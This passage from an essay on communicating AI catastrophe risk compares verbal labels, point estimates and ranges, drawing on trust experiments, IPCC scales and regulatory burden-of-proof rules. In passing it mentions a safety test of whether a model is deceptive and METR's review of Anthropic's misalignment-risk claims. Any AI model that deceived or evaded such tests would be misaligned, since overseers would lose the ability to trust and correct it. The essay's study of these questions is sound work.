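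Shendruk also objects that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. The AI Incident Database lists over 1,600 incidents, including a self-driving car that hit a child and a deepfake scam that cost an 86-year-old woman almost $1 million. These incidents show that the present harms are real, but they don't show that people care less about them after hearing about extinction. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published a test of this in 2025, using three survey experiments with 10,800 participants. Headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk made participants more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about immediate harms.

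### Why not just say "serious risk"?

The essay *Stop talking about p(doom)* advises people who are worried about AI to avoid numbers with a general audience and say "It's risky" instead. A warning can attract attention without a number, as Coxon's "gambling with our lives" did when it started the episode. According to Axios, the warning became far more explosive when Hubinger backed it, but he was a senior employee agreeing with a man who had just resigned, so it's impossible to tell how much of the effect came from the probability he gave.

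Describing a risk in words can hide disagreement. Suppose two advisers tell a minister that AI poses "a serious risk", but one means a 0.5% probability of catastrophe and the other means 20%. In an earlier example, a safety measure was worth buying if that probability was above 2%, so the advisers ought to give opposite recommendations, but they may never notice that they disagree. If they had given ranges of 0.2% to 1% and 10% to 30%, the minister would have seen the disagreement at once.

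Numbers are also easier to check than verbal descriptions of risk. Harford, despite his doubts about p(doom), explains why Tetlock insisted on precise forecasts. A pundit who says that a country "may soon be facing a currency crisis" can never be proved wrong, because the statement defines neither the crisis nor the deadline. Nobody can check a forecast of extinction against the outcome, but people can compare it with the speaker's other statements. If an adviser puts extinction at 20% but opposes a cheap precaution, people can ask how the two positions fit together. This is harder if the adviser said only "serious risk", because the adviser can later claim to have meant a smaller risk.

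According to *Verbal probabilities*, an experimental paper on phrases like "very likely", readers attach very different numbers to the same phrase, and the number depends on the context, including how severe the consequences would be. So readers may take "possible" to mean one probability for extinction and another for rain. Many organisations, including intelligence agencies and doctors' practices, still prefer words because they want to avoid false precision. A numerical range also avoids false precision, and readers are much less likely to misunderstand it.

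### Do ranges damage trust?

Officials often worry that people will stop believing them if they admit they are unsure. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 participants and a fifth on the BBC News website with 1,531.

In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only a point estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others saw the estimate with either a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000) or a sentence saying that there was "some uncertainty" and that the number could be somewhat higher or lower. The table gives their average trust on a seven-point scale.

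| What people read | Trust in the number | Trust in the writers |
|---|---|---|
| Point estimate only | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Point estimate and range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Point estimate and "some uncertainty" | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The small drop in trust from adding a range could easily be chance, unlike the drop from the vague sentence. Across all four online experiments, a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers typically vary), and the vague sentence lowered it by 0.55. Trust in the source fell by 0.03 with the range and 0.21 with the vague sentence. In a live article on the BBC site, readers saw an unemployment rate of 3.9% with or without "between 3.7% and 4.1%". The range had no detectable effect on trust in either the number or the statisticians.

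In their second experiment, van der Bles and colleagues halved and doubled the width of the range, and this made no clear difference to how uncertain people thought the number was. They suspect that people need some context to judge whether a range is wide. If the result holds for AI, readers might react to "5% to 20%" much as they would to "9% to 11%". Many people who prefer ranges want the width to show how thin the evidence is, but readers may not understand that from the width.

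The third experiment compared ranges with and without a point estimate. People who read that unemployment had fallen by 116,000, with a range from 17,000 to 215,000, trusted the number about as much as people who saw only the 116,000. Trust was about half a point lower among people who read that unemployment had fallen "by between 17,000 and 215,000", with no point estimate. A forecaster who wants readers to trust the figures should therefore give a best guess along with the range. Someone with a single credence and a sense of its resilience can do that honestly, but someone who holds a set of probabilities has no best guess to give.

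These experiments concerned facts that someone could in principle count, whereas an AI catastrophe lies in the future. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) came a little closer in a follow-up, *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*. They told 10,519 people in 12 countries that about 17% of people in their seventies who caught Covid needed hospital care. Adding "range between 10% and 34%" lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, while adding a vague sentence about the uncertainty lowered it by 0.26. The range had no clear effect on trust in the people who produced the number.

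In a second study, 2,309 people in Britain read an estimate of daily Covid deaths for either the past week or the coming one. The forecast was 591 deaths a day, and some people also saw its range, 371 to 1,081. The range had no clear effect on trust in either estimate, but the vague sentence again made people trust the number less.

*Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reviews research on how ranges affect trust and finds that most of it shows no loss of trust, and some of it shows a gain. Kerr and colleagues describe an exception, a study in which people who saw a forecast of Covid deaths as a range instead of a single number reported less trust in scientists generally.

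None of this research tested a range for the probability of an event that can happen only once. A reader who sees "371 to 1,081 deaths" knows that one number will turn out to be right. But if the probability of extinction is given as 5% to 20%, no later count will show which number in that range was right, so readers may find the range harder to understand or easier to dismiss.

### How readers interpret probability words

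To make its wording less vague, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments, defines its terms for likelihood numerically. "Very likely" means a probability of at least 90%, "likely" at least 66%, "unlikely" at most 33% and "very unlikely" at most 10%.

The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues tested whether readers understand the words this way, using 25 samples of people from 24 countries, in 17 languages. *Probability judgments under ambiguity and conflict* describes how participants read eight sentences from one of the panel's reports, each with a phrase such as "very unlikely", and gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability the writers had in mind. Their answers were closer to 50% than the panel intended, since people underestimated high probabilities and overestimated low ones, as *Communicating uncertainty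 about facts, numbers and science* reports.

Most estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe are low, so this pattern would tend to alarm readers more than the writer intended. An official who calls extinction "very unlikely" to calm people without quoting a frightening number may leave them imagining a higher probability than the official has in mind.

Putting numbers next to probability words works better than defining the words in a separate table. European food safety officials report in *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* that giving people the panel's conversion table only slightly reduced the misreading. *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* describes an experiment in which 1,202 people read a made-up intelligence assessment that used NATO's probability words, the words with numerical ranges, or the ranges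 alone. People's interpretations matched NATO's definitions significantly better when the numbers were included, with or without the words.

The ranges on such scales are coarse, though. A 2% and a 7% chance of AI catastrophe are both "very unlikely" on the climate panel's scale, so the median LEAP expert's estimate and the highest estimate from AIRO's AI models would share a label. The study of rounded forecasts suggests that merging such figures may reduce most forecasters' accuracy only slightly. But it can hide a difference that matters to a decision, such as whether the probability is above or below 2%.

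### Experts who conflict and experts who share a range

Suppose one expert puts the risk at 5% and another puts it at 20%. A government could publish both figures, or persuade the experts to agree publicly on "5% to 20%". People react differently to these two statements, even though they cover the same numbers.

Smithson, Priest and colleagues (2019), in *Ambiguity and Conflict Aversion When Uncertainty Is in the Outcomes*, asked 470 North American adults to imagine that they ran an art gallery and had hired two pairs of experts to detect forgeries. For example, one pair might agree that between 8 and 12 of 20 paintings were genuine, while in the other pair one expert said 8 and the other said 12. Participants chose to rehire the agreeing pair 65% of the time, or 57% when they saw the verdict on each painting instead of a summary. When choosing between experts who agreed on an exact number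 and experts who agreed on a range, they chose the exact number 84% of the time. The choices were hypothetical and did not affect anyone's pay.

Benjamin and Budescu (2018), in *The Role of Type and Source of Uncertainty*, showed 130 students pairs of expert projections for the rise in sea level at Californian ports over 50 years. In one version, one expert predicted 10 inches and the other 40. In another, both predicted 10 to 40 inches. In a third, one predicted 10 to 25 inches and the other 25 to 40. The students rated the two exact, conflicting projections worst, and their own estimates were closer to the experts' when both experts gave the same range. In a second study, people treated overlapping ranges much like agreement and non-overlapping ranges much like conflict.

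Reporting ranges could make AI experts look less divided. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration ended at 0.12% and the concerned group at 20%, which looks like a contradiction. If they had reported "0.01% to 5%" and "3% to 50%" (invented ranges), readers would probably have seen some common ground. That would be an improvement if the ranges represented what the groups believed. If each group had a single credence, the overlap would only hide their disagreement, and hiding disagreement was the main fault of the phrase "serious risk".

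People may also expect less precision about some subjects than about others. Benjamin and Budescu cite research in which people found moderately imprecise financial forecasts more credible than exact ones. They also describe a study of professional insurers who received risk estimates from two modelling firms. For catastrophes such as floods, the insurers tended to charge more when the firms gave conflicting estimates than when both gave the same range. For ordinary risks such as house fires, they tended to do the opposite. An AI catastrophe has more in common with a flood than with a house fire, so conflicting expert estimates may cause more alarm than a shared range, but this is a guess based on one study of insurers.

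### A survey about AI extinction

On 11 March 2026, Soares gave a talk at Harvard about why advanced AI would probably kill everyone, followed by a discussion and questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 people in the audience gave before and after the event to a survey that asked directly about human extinction from AI.

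In the survey, people chose one of seven ranges, such as "5–20%", for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment, assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. They also rated their confidence, from "pure guess" to a "firm, unchangeable view", which comes close to measuring resilience.

The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, and average confidence rose from 2.7 to 3.0 on a five-point scale. People who had known little about the subject changed their answers most. Nine of the 15 who had heard only a little about it raised their estimates and none lowered them, while two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them. This audience's answers changed more in an hour or so than the specialists' answers in the adversarial collaboration did over eight weeks of argument.

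The results call for caution because the audience had chosen to attend a talk based on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the speaker co-wrote the study. No comparison group heard a different talk. The survey also can't show whether people react differently to a number than to a range, because the researchers varied neither. But it does show that ordinary people can answer one question about a probability and another about how sure they are of it, and that a persuasive speaker can raise both.

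### Separate scales for likelihood and confidence

The climate panel also rates likelihood and confidence separately in its reports. Its confidence scale has five levels, from "very low" to "very high". Authors choose a level by judging how good the evidence is and how far experts agree. American government scientists use the same system. *Imprecise Uncertain Reasoning* gives an example in which they call it "virtually certain", with "high confidence", that extreme heat will become more frequent and intense as the world warms.

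With two scales, an expert could say "a 10% chance of AI catastrophe by 2050, with very low confidence". That would give a government much of what Lohn wants from his two extra questions about the evidence. Defenders of single credences could accept the confidence rating as a rough statement of resilience. People who hold sets of probabilities could also use the scales, replacing the 10% with a range.

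The panel's rules would make it harder to publish a p(doom) without a confidence level. Under its 2010 guidance, authors may omit the confidence level beside a probability only if their confidence is high or very high. Nobody could claim that much confidence about AI extinction, because the evidence is thin and experts disagree by a factor of a hundred or more. Every figure would have to carry the words "low confidence" or "very low confidence". Headline writers might still drop those words, as they dropped "more than".

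Stating the uncertainty doesn't prevent a political fight either. Benjamin and Budescu describe a report for North Carolina that projected a sea-level rise of 39 inches by 2100, with a range of 15 to 55. Local groups that feared for the economy campaigned against the projection, and officials then banned policies based on it.

### What companies and governments report

Official documents about AI mostly describe risk in words. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, asks them to estimate the probability and severity of harm from each large-scale risk. Companies may use words or numbers, and the code requires neither a single number nor a range. They may give a score such as "moderate", a pair of ratings such as "unlikely" and "high impact", or a range of percentages with a range of damage in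 euros.

The International AI Safety Report, written by a large group of experts with the backing of some thirty governments, also gives no overall probability of catastrophe. The first edition, in January 2025, reported that some experts considered loss of control over AI implausible, others thought it likely, and others saw a modest probability that deserved attention because the harm would be so severe. Scribner cites the 2026 edition for the judgment that today's systems can't make humanity lose control. That judgment concerns present abilities, so it is compatible with Hubinger's ">10%".

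Anthropic's own risk reports also concern the present. According to Maxwell, the company's August 2026 report described the risk of catastrophe from highly capable AI carrying out research on its own as low. Anthropic added that it was less confident of this than before and saw "early signs of potential acceleration". Like the climate panel, the company stated separately how likely the harm is and how sure it is of that judgment. But the panel defines its likelihood terms with numbers. Without a definition, a reader can't tell whether "low" means 1% or one in 100,000.

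In October 2026 METR published a review of another part of Anthropic's risk reporting, its claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. But it called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

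A risk rating needs an explanation. Two companies could both report a "low" risk, one because its models are well aligned and the other because its models are too weak to be dangerous. The second company's rating would be much less resilient, since it could change with its next model.

### When the range crosses the limit

In some industries, regulators compare the risk with a fixed limit. American aviation officials, for example, want any failure that would destroy an airliner to happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. A government could set a limit for AI too, such as a 1% chance of catastrophe over ten years. That figure is invented for illustration, and most people would consider it far too high.

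A single number is easy to compare with a 1% limit, and the company may release its system if the number is lower. If the estimate is a range that includes 1%, the decision depends on who has the burden of proof. The regulator compares the upper end of the range with the limit if the developer must prove the system is safe, and the lower end if the regulator must prove it is dangerous.

| Range and best estimate | Use the best estimate | Developer must prove safety | Regulator must prove danger |
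|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 0.5%, best estimate 0.3% | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| 0.1% to 5%, best estimate 0.7% | Allow | Block | Allow |
| 0.1% to 5%, best estimate 2% | Block | Block | Allow |
| 2% to 20%, best estimate 8% | Block | Block | Block |

In the two middle rows, the decision depends more on who bears the burden of proof than on anything in the evidence. Both kinds of rule exist elsewhere. A drug company has to show that a medicine is safe and effective before selling it, while for decades American officials had to show that a chemical already on the market was dangerous before they could restrict it. Insisting that the evidence supports only a range doesn't settle whether to allow the system. A single number lets someone apply the limit without discussing the burden of proof, but the choice of 0.7% or 2% then settles that question implicitly.

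The burden of proof also affects who wants to learn more about the risk. If the regulator has to prove danger, a company benefits from ignorance, because its system can't be found over the limit while the low end of the range is near zero. If the company has to prove safety, it has a reason to pay for research that might bring the high end down.

Even then, the incentive can fail. In the earlier safety test, a model had exactly a 10% chance of being deceptive, and a clean result turned this into a range of 2.4% to 11%. If the limit for deception were 10.5%, the model would pass before the test and fail after a clean result, so its developer would do better not to run the test. A regulator can prevent this by requiring the test.

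Both sides would also have an interest in who counts as an expert. A rule based on the upper probability gives the most worried panelist a veto, and one based on the lower probability gives it to the least worried. A single pooled number is less sensitive to one extreme opinion, but the parties can then argue about the pooling method, since the mean probability and the geometric mean of the odds may fall on opposite sides of the limit.

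The regulator also has to decide whether the limit applies to each system or to all systems together. If each of 50 systems has an independent 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, each is well below a 1% limit, but the chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is 4.9%.

The European code avoids some of these arguments because its signatories set their own limits, defined mainly by what a model can do, and add a safety margin. Evaluators can test whether a model gives a novice substantial help with a biological weapon far more easily than they can estimate the probability of extinction. But someone still has to judge how much risk remains below those limits and how wide the margin should be. A regulator who thinks the risk estimates are poor can ask for a wider margin, which puts more of the burden on the developer.

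METR's verdict on Anthropic shows how much the standard of proof can matter, even without any numbers. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was probably low, so Anthropic would pass if it only had to show that much, but it would fail if it had to rule out a higher risk with confidence.
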